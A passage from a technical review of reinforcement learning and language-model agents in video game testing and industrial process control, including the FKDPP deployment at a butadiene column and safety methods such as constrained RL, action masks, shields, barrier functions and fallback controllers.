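1. Train an agent with SAC until it scores on 90% of attempts or stops improving for 50,000 steps.
2. Let it score 100 goals, and record the average shot position and the most common shot type.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10% of attempts.
4. Train a new agent, giving no reward for a shot within 2 m of a listed strategy that used the same shot type.

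For example, if the list contains a backhand from a certain spot, the agent gets no reward for a backhand 1.5 m from that spot, but it gets the full reward for a backhand 2.5 m away or a snapshot from the original spot. The list stays fixed while each agent trains, which makes training more stable than in methods that learn what counts as "different" at the same time. Testers who know nothing about RL can also understand and change the 2 m rule.

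On a single PC, a sequence of 10 agents took 14 hours and a sequence of 30 took 48 hours. In the longer sequence, the first 10 agents all found a strategy good enough for the list, but only 9 of the next 20 did.

When Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an outdated build in which those exploits still worked. RAID can therefore find faults that matter to testers, but these six matches don't show that it can find faults testers would miss. Fuchs and colleagues also don't say how many exploits the testers had found, so the share that RAID missed is unknown.

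Some agents scored without shooting. The researchers' setup recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so it missed these goals, and later agents could presumably earn reward for scoring the same way. Fuchs and colleagues corrected this fault by using the puck's last position before the goal.

The rule also missed some shots because it used the average shot position. One agent shot from either of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 m from the average, so later agents could still earn reward for shooting from those positions. If an agent divided its shots equally between two spots 5 m apart, the average would be 2.5 m from each, and the rule would exclude neither.

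RAID also cannot confirm that a fix has worked. The two sequences found somewhat different strategies, so an exploit may be missing from a second run by chance. Replaying the old agent is also unreliable, because a small change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make the agent fail even if a human could still adapt and score. Testers therefore have to try the exploit themselves. They also have to decide which of RAID's strategies are exploits and which are good hockey.

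### Guiding an agent by the game's code

An agent can visit every place in a game without running all of its code, because the game may run different functions in the same room depending on whether the player opens a chest, fights or drops an item. In *CA2* (2026), Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues at Ubisoft, McGill University and the Mila institute therefore gave an agent the call stack, which records the functions the game is running, and asked it to reach a chosen function. They tested this in Crafter, a small survival game, and in a robot game built with the Godot engine.

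They trained the agents on recordings of people playing, because running a game with code tracking is too slow for the millions of steps that RL often needs. The best version learned to predict the person's next action from the target function, the call stack and the state of the game. That is closer to imitation than to trial and error. The call stack helped in both games:

| Measure | Crafter: without | Crafter: with | Godot: without | Godot: with |
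|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the chosen function | 48.8% | 56.5% | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| Functions reached at least once | 93.0% | 96.9% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

These are averages over five seeds, but Adaikkappan and colleagues used the best model from each seed, which probably overstates the results for both versions. They measured functions reached, not bugs found. The agent may also struggle to reach code that nobody reached in the recordings, where untested faults are most likely to remain. Tracking the code added less than 8% to the running time in these small games, but they expect the overhead to be a serious limit in large ones.

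### Language models as testers

A language model can read a quest's instructions and try to follow them without training on the game. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, a tester built around OpenAI's GPT-4o. TITAN gives the model a short description of the game's state, with health reduced to high, medium or low, and a list of about five sensible actions. After 20 actions without progress, TITAN prompts the model to review its previous attempts and assess whether a bug might be the cause.

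They compared TITAN with an RL tester called Wuji, a simpler language-model agent called ReAct and three professional testers on 20 tasks in two commercial online role-playing games. TITAN completed 95% of the tasks, Wuji 82%, ReAct 83% and the professionals all of them. The bugs came from the games' past bug reports. For the first game, the counts by type were:

| Type of bug | TITAN | ReAct | Wuji (RL) | Human testers |
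|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Hang (the game or task stops) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

TITAN found six more bugs in the second game, but the paper's tables give different numbers for the bugs the other testers found there. The comparison also put Wuji and the professionals at a disadvantage, because Wuji had at most 60 minutes to learn each task and the professionals were new to both games. TITAN took 704 minutes on the first game's tasks, compared with 1,138 for the professionals. Wang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 30% but do not give a cost in dollars. They also say that TITAN found four previously unknown bugs and that eight commercial testing teams use it.

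Newer models make fewer false reports. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, describe Buddy, a tester from the studio Riot Games that connects an ordinary language model to a game through commands such as "talk to this character". They tested it in an unpublished role-playing game, so the models could not have read a walkthrough. Each of 48 quests had a clean version and one with a planted bug:

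| Model | Planted bugs found | Other real bugs found | Reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 48 (43.8%) | 3 | 36 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 10 | 74 | 2.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 11 | 67 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 10 | 56 | 10.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol graded the reports for correctness, including its own, using the game's code and the list of planted bugs. Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per quest, while the other two had 30.

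In separate runs, the median cost of playing through the whole game ranged from $0.49 to $13.60, depending on the model. The player could not die in those runs and won every fight instantly. Maniar and Banatt do not give the cost of the bug tests, so we cannot calculate a cost per bug from these figures.

*GBQA* (2026), a benchmark for language-model testers, scores them by the share of known bugs they find, on the grounds that people can filter out false reports with little effort. But as with the USB robot's alarms, false reports can outnumber correct ones when faults are rare. At Argon's rate of six false reports in 96 trials, a check of 1,000 quests containing ten bugs would produce about six correct reports and 60 false ones.

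Buddy's repeat tests can require much less computation. After a successful playthrough, a language model writes a script that pursues the same goal and checks the game's state before each action. One such script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes without using a model. Unlike RAID's agents, these scripts are meant to be rerun on later builds, although early versions failed when they relied on the recorded position of a character who moved.

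### Reaching a fault and recognising it

A test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell when the game has behaved wrongly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, that reaching a fault and recognising it are different abilities. A crash is easy to recognise because the program stops. But if a quest gives the player the wrong reward, an agent can complete the quest and collect its own training reward without reporting the fault.

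One of the logic bugs TITAN found was in a task that required the player to defeat six enemies but sometimes moved on after five. Wang and colleagues explain in one passage that professional testers missed the bug because they sometimes moved on without noticing, and in another that the testers defeated all six enemies and saw the game behave correctly. A better oracle, such as an automatic count of defeated enemies, would help with the first problem, and more varied play would help with the second.

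Designers can write some oracles as code. Wuji's original version used four, based on 1,349 real bugs, and found three new bugs, which the developers confirmed, in two commercial games. When the rule is clear, code is also more accurate than a model's judgment. The survey by Luo and colleagues cites a test on 100 generated games in which automatic checks had a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 78% for a model given video. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, and Fuchs and colleagues did not anticipate a goal without a shot.

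Visual faults are harder to define in code. In another study that the survey cites, a model looked for faults in 41 hours of industrial game footage, and on average about half of its alarms were correct.

When a learned agent fails to finish a task, the cause may be a bug in the game or the agent's own lack of skill. For example, an agent trained to fly in Battlefield may fail to reach a rooftop because an invisible wall blocks it or because it flies badly. Testers who use such failures to find bugs need to know how often the agent fails when the game works correctly.

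### What each kind of tester misses

The methods have different blind spots, some of which follow from their design rather than from measured results:

| Tester | Faults it is likely to miss |
|---|---|
| Scripted bots | Faults off the planned routes, or in places that need difficult control |
| RL agents | Faults that neither affect the reward nor trigger a separate check, such as wrong quest text |
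| Code-aware agents | Wrong results from functions that run without crashing |
| Language models using game commands | Broken buttons and menus, and faults that depend on fast timing |
| Human testers | Faults that need unusual or very repetitive play |

Variety of play also matters within each kind. In one of the online games, players could use an item through an on-screen button or through the inventory, and the button made the game hang. TITAN found the bug by trying the button, but Wuji missed it because it always used the inventory. Buddy could miss a similar bug because its command "talk to this character" walks the player into range and opens the conversation without testing the controls a customer would use.

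A language model that works from the screen, with a mouse and keyboard, can test those controls, but it plays less well. According to the survey by Luo and colleagues, such agents succeeded on 68% to 76% of tasks across 20 games when allowed ten attempts, compared with 92% for people. Most failures involved real-time timing or small items on the screen. EA's hockey agents had little trouble with timing, but their only information about hockey came from the reward, so they would not have responded to an error such as a misspelt name on the scoreboard.

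## Chemical plants, gas processing and factory heating, 2018 to 2026

Chemical plants leave much less room for trial and error than game testing, where an agent can fail thousands of times without doing harm. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) therefore developed an RL algorithm meant to learn from few trials. They introduced the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018, and it has since controlled part of a chemical plant in Japan and part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

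### How FKDPP learns from few trials

The 2018 paper tested FKDPP in a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints, from ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes a simulator of such a plant, which has eight sections and recycles unused ethylene and acetic acid. A disturbance in one section can therefore spread through the others and return, making it hard to isolate the effect of any single valve.

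The "dynamic policy programming" in the name is a method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Azar, Gómez and Kappen proposed it in *Dynamic Policy Programming with Function Approximation*. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy changes its preferences in a given state. The measure of change is the relative entropy:

D = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π̄(a)]

Here π(a) is the new probability of action a, π̄(a) is the old one, and the sum covers all the actions. The penalty is D/η, so a smaller η holds the policy back more. Miao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization*, set out the update that results, which is equivalent to:

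π(a) ∝ π̄(a) × exp(η Q(a))

Q(a) is the estimated return from action a, including any later penalties. Suppose a policy closes a valve slightly 20% of the time, leaves it alone 60% of the time and opens it slightly 20% of the time. After a few noisy trials, the estimated returns from these actions are 10, 10 and 12. With η = 0.5, the update raises the chance of opening the valve to 40%, whereas a rule that always takes the action with the highest estimate would now open it every time. If the estimated return from opening drops to 9 after the next trials, the chance falls back to 29%. The gradual update prevents a few lucky results from overturning the policy, and PPO's band on probability ratios has a similar purpose.

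A kernel measures how similar two situations are. FKDPP uses one to estimate the value of a new situation from stored ones, giving more weight to those that are similar. If a tank is now 52% full, for example, one common kernel with a width of 5 percentage points gives a weight of 0.92 to an earlier reading of 50% and 0.28 to one of 60%. Such estimates can be useful with little data, but the computation grows quickly with the number of sensors and stored samples.

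"Factorial" refers to how the algorithm divides up the decision. If each of five valves has five possible moves, a single agent has to compare 3,125 combinations. Five agents with one valve each compare only 25 moves in total. But each agent learns while the others are changing what they do, so the same move may work in one trial and fail in the next. This problem is less severe because all the policies change slowly. Miao and colleagues, who include one of FKDPP's developers, identify three remaining limits: FKDPP can choose only from a fixed set of moves, does not use deep networks, and does not let the agents share information during training.

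Miao and colleagues report that FKDPP beat a control strategy designed by human experts on production, profit and safety in the simulated plant. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested a version with a faster kernel approximation in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*. This version also produced more vinyl acetate, but they describe its performance as comparable to that of a leading model-based controller.

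### Four hours of practice on three water tanks

Yokogawa and NAIST next tried a related algorithm, without the factorial part, on real equipment. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a test on a training rig where water runs from a top tank through a middle one to a bottom one. The controller had to bring the bottom tank to 30% by adjusting the valve that feeds the top one, so each adjustment took a while to affect the level at the bottom.

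Every 2 seconds, the agent left the valve alone or moved it by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction. The reward was 3 when the level was exactly on target and fell by 0.1 for each point of error. Each trial lasted 200 steps and began with the bottom tank empty. The agent finished learning after 30 trials, which took about 4 hours. It needed 6,000 steps, whereas many deep RL algorithms need millions.

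Takami and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times with each of two versions of the agent, and compared both with a PID controller:

| Controller | Time to settle | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 s | 29.96% |
| RL, one set of readings per step | Did not settle | 26.56% |
| RL, four sets of readings per step | 82 s | 31.36% |

The extra readings probably helped because they showed whether the levels were rising or falling.

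The better RL agent settled much faster than the PID controller, but held the level 1.4 points too high on average. A PID controller corrects for accumulated error, so it keeps adjusting until the error is gone. Standard RL does not provide this "offset-free" control or a guarantee of stability, and Bloor and colleagues say both remain critical in process plants.

The comparison was probably biased in RL's favour in two ways. Takami and colleagues tuned the PID controller with a 1942 method that often produces overshoot, as it did here, and a more carefully tuned controller might have settled sooner. They also tested the RL agent on the task it had practised, filling an empty tank to 30%.

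The four hours do not include the time engineers spend finding settings that work. Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) write in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* that this search takes up a large part of the time needed to set up RL. A method they used for comparison performed well only within a narrow range of settings.

### Two valves on a butadiene column

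FKDPP's first industrial use was at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. A distillation column, heated by steam and by waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Changes in the supply of waste heat disturb the column, as do rain and sudden changes in air temperature.

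Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with its distributed control system (DCS) and with advanced process control (APC), which uses a model of the process to adjust setpoints.

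The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, describes the stages as Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials presented them in 2026:

1. The team built a simulator of the plant and trained the policy in it. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, puts the training at about 30 trials.
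2. Engineers checked the policy's choices against plant data. If they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy saving, they went back to training.
3. For six months, the policy only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the valve settings they accepted into the DCS.
4. The policy then controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active.

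According to Yokogawa (2022), the engineers' checks on past data included periods when something had gone wrong. The engineers also asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with the policy's instructions on live data. While the policy only gave advice, the team could test it on the real column and a person could still reject a bad action, which is a low-risk way to find errors in a simulator.

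The policy controlled the two valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant had decided beforehand that 30 days would count as success, and the test ended when scheduled maintenance began. Sakura reports that no operator took over and that all the product met its specification.

Some coverage overstated this achievement. The policy controlled two valves on one column, but JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days* reported that AI had run "a chemical plant". Hasegawa also writes that the column had previously met its specification most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets. If those upsets came at random about once a month, 31% of 35-day periods under manual control would have had none.

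Several operators distrusted the policy at first. During the 35 days, they phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The manager told them to wait, so the result of "no manual takeover" depended partly on that instruction. The instruction was reasonable only because the operators could have stopped the policy at any time. Yokogawa's case study presents the episode as nervousness that has since passed.

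### From five weeks to four years

After the maintenance shutdown, the companies continued the test for a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy kept the column stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that the same control model could remain in use despite changes made to the plant during the shutdown. Takamitsu Matsubara of NAIST, who helped develop FKDPP, cited this as a sign of robustness.

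According to the company's later case study, however, Yokogawa had revised the model using data from the plant, and the new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. The old model may have been usable after the maintenance, but most of the year's results must have come from its replacement. The results show that a revised policy can remain stable for a year, but they are weaker evidence that a policy can handle changes to a plant without being revised.

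By 2026, the column had been under learned control for more than four years, and Sakura said there had been no problems related to the model. If the policy acts every 15 minutes, as the operators did, it makes about 140,000 decisions in four years of continuous operation. If those decisions were independent and none was harmful, the true rate of harmful actions would probably be below one in 47,000. The same calculation for 35 days, or 3,360 decisions, gives a limit of about one in 1,100.

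These limits depend on what counts as a "problem related to the model", which neither company defines. The companies also don't say how often operators switched the policy off. Still, four years of routine use are better evidence of reliability than the 35-day test, because a plant's staff have little reason to keep a controller that regularly upsets the column. The controller holds the level within 5% of the target, and the staff want to reduce that to 2%.

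### What the 40% steam saving measures

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa say that the policy cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote to Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the 40% is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the steam the column uses. If it were a quarter, for example, the cut would save 10% of the column's total.

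Changes in the supply of waste heat could also affect the result. Suppose keeping the level steady takes 10 units of heat, of which waste heat supplies 5 one year and 7 the next, and steam supplies the rest. Steam use falls from 5 units to 3, or 40%, even if the system controls the valves no better than before. There is no evidence that this happened at Yokkaichi, but the companies' accounts do not give the supply of waste heat, the amount of butadiene produced or the periods they compared.

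Some saving is plausible because, according to the staff, the policy can work both valves at once and a person cannot, so it could use waste heat that the operators had to leave unused. But another automatic controller that coordinated both valves might also have saved steam, so the 40% figure does not show how much of the saving required RL. The team that tested Trane's cooling plants switched between controllers on alternate days. ENEOS Materials could do something similar by returning to manual operation for a few scattered weeks and comparing steam use per tonne of butadiene, though this would mean some extra work for its operators.

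### Aramco's gas plant and fractionation unit

In 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that several FKDPP agents were controlling part of the Fadhili gas plant. The plant removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas by washing it with an amine solution, which absorbs them. Steam then heats the solution to drive them out so that it can be reused. Operators can protect the quality of the gas by circulating more solution than necessary, but heating the extra solution wastes steam. A controller that reacts quickly to changes could circulate less extra solution.

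Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports that Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator and introduced them in three phases, until they controlled the core of the process. Early results showed that the process used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and that operators had much less work.

The companies announced these figures before finishing their detailed evaluation, although Yokogawa's chief executive said the results had "already exceeded expectations". The announcement leaves out how long the agents had been running, what the companies compared them with, and whether the plant was treating the same amount of gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering published the same text, so its article is not independent confirmation. The amine and steam savings may also largely overlap, since heating less amine solution takes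 less steam.

In a separate project, Aramco has tried RL on a fractionation unit, which separates natural gas liquids into products such as propane and butane. *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry* (Patel, 2026) describes an agent that learned the unit's trade-off between production and energy use, and how that trade-off shifted with prices.

The trade-off is nonlinear because each additional tonne of steam recovers less product than the one before. For example, a unit might recover 20 tonnes of product an hour with 10 tonnes of steam, 21 tonnes with 12, and 21.4 tonnes with 14. If the product is worth $100 a tonne, the best amount of steam is 14 tonnes when steam costs $15 a tonne, 12 tonnes at $30 and 10 tonnes at $60. An agent that had learned only the best setting at one price would earn less than it could when the price changed.

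Patel, who works for Aramco, writes that RL for process plants needs to be safe and explainable and to learn quickly. The published account is a one-page abstract. It shows that Aramco has used its own method on a real unit, but not how well the method worked, because it gives no figures for profit, energy or reliability.

### A factory heating system in simulation and in reality

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt ran a more open comparison at the ETA Research Factory, where they could control heat demand and repeat a test under nearly the same conditions. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's successes and failures.

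The heating system had a gas boiler, two combined heat and power units (which burn gas to produce both heat and electricity), and a storage tank that the controller could charge or discharge. A second tank, the buffer, stood between these machines and the users of the heat. The agent's main task was to keep the buffer hot enough, at 70 °C during production and 55 °C otherwise. It could also save money by running the two power units when electricity was expensive and storing the heat for later.

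The agent acted every 3 minutes. It had three options for each of the four machines, or 81 combinations. The team trained it with PPO in a simulator calibrated on data from the factory. They compared it with the factory's usual rules for 90 days in simulation and 3 days on the real system:

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: RL | Real: rules | Real: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
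| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of the power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18% and kept the buffer slightly closer to its target temperature. On the real system, it cost 4% more than the rules and let the temperature fall short by 3.5 °C, about three times the shortfall under the rules. It still did slightly better only on emissions. The agent's behaviour was stable, and the rules could take over whenever the buffer's temperature left its permitted range.

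In the simulation, the power units ran for an average of only 4.4 hours at a time, compared with 15.6 under the rules, and frequent starts wear them out. A restriction on the agent's actions enforced the manufacturer's minimum run of 3 hours.

### Why the heating policy did worse on the real system

The agent used the same strategy in simulation and reality. It kept the storage tank in constant use, switching often between charging and discharging, and never ran the second power unit. This steadied the temperature but didn't take advantage of changes in electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest three related reasons:

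- The agent received current prices but no forecasts of prices or demand, so it could not tell whether to wait for a better hour.
- The reward may have given too little weight to savings that arrived long after the action.
- The discount factor counted later savings for too little. To look a week ahead at 3-minute steps, the agent would need a γ of about 0.9997.

These reasons explain why the agent missed possible savings, but they also applied in the simulator, where it still beat the rules. Lademann and colleagues attribute the drop on the real system to the simulator. Over two days of validation, its energy totals were wrong by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several of its settings had also reached the edge of their permitted ranges during calibration, which suggests that they were compensating for a missing effect or a faulty measurement.

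Totals can hide errors that cancel out, so an error of 5% or 6% may be less reassuring than it looks beside a predicted saving of 18%. For example, a simulated storage tank might release heat too quickly in one hour and too slowly in the next. A policy that constantly switches between charging and discharging depends on how the tank behaves from hour to hour.

The three-day test was too short to show which controller was cheaper, because it covered only three daily price cycles and less than half of a weekly one. The two real runs also began with different amounts of stored heat. If the factory needed 3,000 kWh of heat over the three days, an extra 110 kWh in the tanks at the start would supply nearly 4% of it, a share as large as the whole cost difference. Dividing cost by energy used makes the runs easier to compare, but may not fully remove the advantage of starting with more heat.

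The temperature result is more convincing because the difference was large. The rules also fell short by 1.1 K in both settings, so the real test was probably not much harder than the simulated one. A 3-day simulation of the same conditions would have shown more directly how much of the drop came from the simulator. Lademann and colleagues also warn that one research factory cannot represent all industrial heating, and that a production plant would bring further technical and organisational problems.

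### RL compared with model predictive control

Fixed rules are easy to run and understand, but they do not plan ahead. Model predictive control (MPC), which solves a new planning problem at every step, is a stronger competitor to RL. An RL agent does most of its computing during training and can then choose an action almost at once. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), this speed is an advantage when random disturbances matter, because MPC can take too long to plan for many possible futures. With three possible disturbances at each step, a 10-step plan must account for 59,049 futures.

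On/off decisions create a similar problem. At the ETA factory, 81 combinations per step would give about 10¹⁹ possible plans for the next half hour. MPC software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the search can still require a lot of computation.

MPC is easier to adapt than RL when conditions or limits change. Engineers can enter a new temperature limit or electricity tariff, and MPC will use it in the next plan, whereas an RL policy may need retraining. Lademann and colleagues add that changes to the equipment can also mean updating the simulator and searching for new training settings. MPC avoids only part of this work, because its model also needs updating when the equipment changes.

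The published comparisons do not show that either RL or MPC is better in general. Bloor and colleagues cite a bioprocess study in which RL outperformed MPC with a nonlinear model. The RL policy trained on an approximate model and then kept learning from the process itself, so it could correct for errors in the model. In the vinyl acetate simulation, RL and model-based control performed about equally well.

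Evidence from real equipment is scarcer. The ETA trial comes from a wider project, *Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, that compared several controllers on the same heating system. In their paper on the challenges, Lademann and colleagues give results only for RL and the fixed rules. At Yokkaichi, APC had failed before RL succeeded, but the companies do not say what kind of model the APC used or how much effort went into it. Sakura said ENEOS Materials did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked.

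Engineers can also combine RL with MPC or PID control. Bloor and colleagues describe a system in which an RL agent sets an economic schedule and MPC carries it out within the plant's limits. In another, RL updates the MPC model as a catalyst becomes less active. A third builds the structure of a PID controller into the policy network. All three use RL for the part of the job that is hard to model or tune by hand and leave the rest to a method that engineers already understand.

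### How the plant reports and the ETA trial can both be right

RL apparently saved 40% of the relevant steam at Yokkaichi and saved no money at the ETA factory. The two results answer different questions:

| Site | What RL controlled | Compared with | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi | Two valves on a column | Operators working by hand | The plant's owner and the vendor |
| Fadhili | Acid gas removal | Not stated | The plant's owner and the vendor |
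| ETA factory | Four machines in a heating system | Automatic rules | University researchers |

The policy at Yokkaichi only had to keep one level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, which it could do by responding to current conditions. The ETA agent had to balance cost, temperature and wear while prices changed through the day, which required planning many hours ahead without forecasts.

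The baselines also differed. The ETA rules already switched machines automatically and kept the temperature close to its target, so RL had less to improve. At Yokkaichi, the alternative was a person who could attend to two valves only about every 15 minutes. A policy could do much better than that person and still do worse than a good automatic controller.

Preparation may also explain part of the gap. Operators at Yokkaichi reviewed the policy's recommendations for six months before it took control, and Yokogawa later replaced it with an improved version. Lademann and colleagues describe no similar period of advice and revision at the ETA factory. Their result is closer to what a policy can do when it is first moved from a simulator to real equipment.

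Published cases are not a random sample either, because vendors have little reason to announce failed projects. Suppose a company ran 20 projects in which RL made no difference, and chance effects such as weather gave the measured savings a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 would still typically show a saving of about 9%. Variation of that size could not plausibly explain the 40% at Yokkaichi, but it could explain much of an early figure like Fadhili's 5% saving in electricity. Yokogawa does not say in its announcements how many plants have tried FKDPP and given it up. The ETA paper may have the opposite bias, since it was written to describe the difficulties of using RL in industry.

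## Limits, fallbacks and rules around a learned controller, 2018 to 2026

None of the plants described so far relied on a learned policy alone. At Yokkaichi, the policy worked within fixed limits while the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active. At the ETA factory, the old rules took over when the buffer tank left its permitted temperature range. Engineers have several ways to protect equipment from a learned controller, ranging from weak methods that only discourage harmful actions during training to strong ones that can take control away from the policy.

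### Penalties and constraints in training

The simplest protection is a penalty in the reward. At the ETA factory, the reward included penalties for temperature errors, starting machines and running the power units too briefly. Lademann and colleagues report that the team used the old rules' behaviour as a reference for setting the weights.

A penalty does not guarantee that a learned controller will stay within a limit, because training favours a breach whenever the points gained exceed the penalty. In the water tank example from the first section, letting the level stand too high for an hour saved 120 points, while the penalty was 5 points for each of 20 steps, or 100 points in total. Any penalty below 6 points a step would have failed, and the designer could not have known that figure without working out the saving.

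Constrained RL adjusts the penalty during training. The designer sets a budget d for some average cost C, such as the number of steps per day outside the limits. Training then maximises

R − λ(C − d)

where R is the average return and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as the penalty. After each round of training, the program updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + k(C − d))

The constant k sets how fast the penalty λ changes. Suppose the budget is 2 steps a day, k is 0.1 and λ starts at 5. The policy lets the tank level stay too high for 20 steps a day, so λ rises by 1.8 to 6.8. The penalty now outweighs the gain from the breach, so the policy stops. λ then falls by 0.2 each round until it drops below 6, when the gain outweighs the penalty and the breach resumes. In the long run, about one round in ten has an hour-long breach every day, and the average is exactly the budgeted 2 steps a day.

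Real training changes a policy more gradually, but the policy can swing back and forth similarly. Even when the policy settles, the guarantee covers only the average in the training environment. Bloor and colleagues distinguish constrained RL from safe RL, which must also prevent breaches while the agent is learning. This extra requirement is essential on a working plant, though it doesn't matter in a simulator.

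### Action masks and shields

An action mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy would close a valve 20% of the time, leave it alone 30% of the time and open it 50% of the time, a mask that forbids opening raises the probability of closing it to 40% and of leaving it alone to 60%. The ETA factory's 3-hour minimum run for its power units was a mask of this kind.

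A mask prevents the agent from choosing a forbidden action, whatever the reward. However, someone has to specify correctly which actions are harmful in each situation. This is easy for a minimum running time, which needs only a clock, but harder when an action's harm appears several steps later.

A shield works out such delayed consequences from a formal model, which lists the possible states and everything that could follow each action. A program first marks the states that break a limit. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. Alshiekh and colleagues combined this technique with RL in 2018.

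Suppose the tank has a limit of 90% and an inlet valve that must stay open for three steps once it opens. The level rises by 1 or 2 percentage points a step while the valve is open and never rises while it is closed. A mask that checked only the next step would allow the valve to open at 88%, because the level could reach at most 90% in that step. But the valve would then stay open for two more steps, and the level could reach 94%. A shield would allow the valve to open only at 84% or below.

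A shield guarantees that the tank never passes its limit if it starts in an unmarked state and the model includes everything the real tank can do. If heavy rain can raise the level by 3 points a step and the model leaves this out, the proof no longer applies. Shields also become hard to compute for large systems. Five connected tanks with 100 possible levels each have 10 billion combinations, so engineers have to use coarser models.

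### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives a similar guarantee without a list of states. The engineer defines a number h that measures the remaining margin, so h is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. For the tank, h is 90 minus the level. A filter then allows only actions that satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, at least half the margin must remain after each step, so the level can approach the limit but not cross it.

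Suppose the tank level is 88%. Each unit of valve action adds 1 point to the level, and the engineer assumes that disturbances add at most 0.5. The margin is 2 points, so the next level may be 89% at most, which limits the action to 0.5. If the policy proposes 2, the filter reduces it to 0.5, but it leaves a proposal of 0.3 unchanged.

If the real disturbance is 1.8, the level rises to 88 + 0.5 + 1.8 = 90.3% and exceeds the limit even though the filter worked as designed, because the filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model.

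The tank can absorb some error in the model at 88%, but less as the level rises:

| Level | Margin | Largest permitted action | Largest disturbance that keeps the level within 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 89% | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 89.5% | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The negative actions in the table also require equipment that can lower the level when it is near the limit. An inlet valve that can only close would not be enough.

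The engineer could instead assume disturbances of up to 1.8. The filter would then require draining from 86.4% rather than 89%, so the plant would lose some storage but gain protection. The Trane cooling controller also checked each action before using it, but it relied on learned predictions with an allowance for uncertainty, so the check did not prove that the action was safe.

### Switching to a fallback controller

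A monitor can also watch the plant and hand control to a conventional fallback controller when the plant nears an unsafe state. This can be the strongest of these methods because it requires no proof about the learned policy. The guarantee instead depends on the monitor switching in time and the fallback being able to recover from any state in which it takes over. If the tank's level can rise by 1.5 points a step and the fallback needs two steps to stop it, the switch has to happen by 87% to keep the level from passing 90%.

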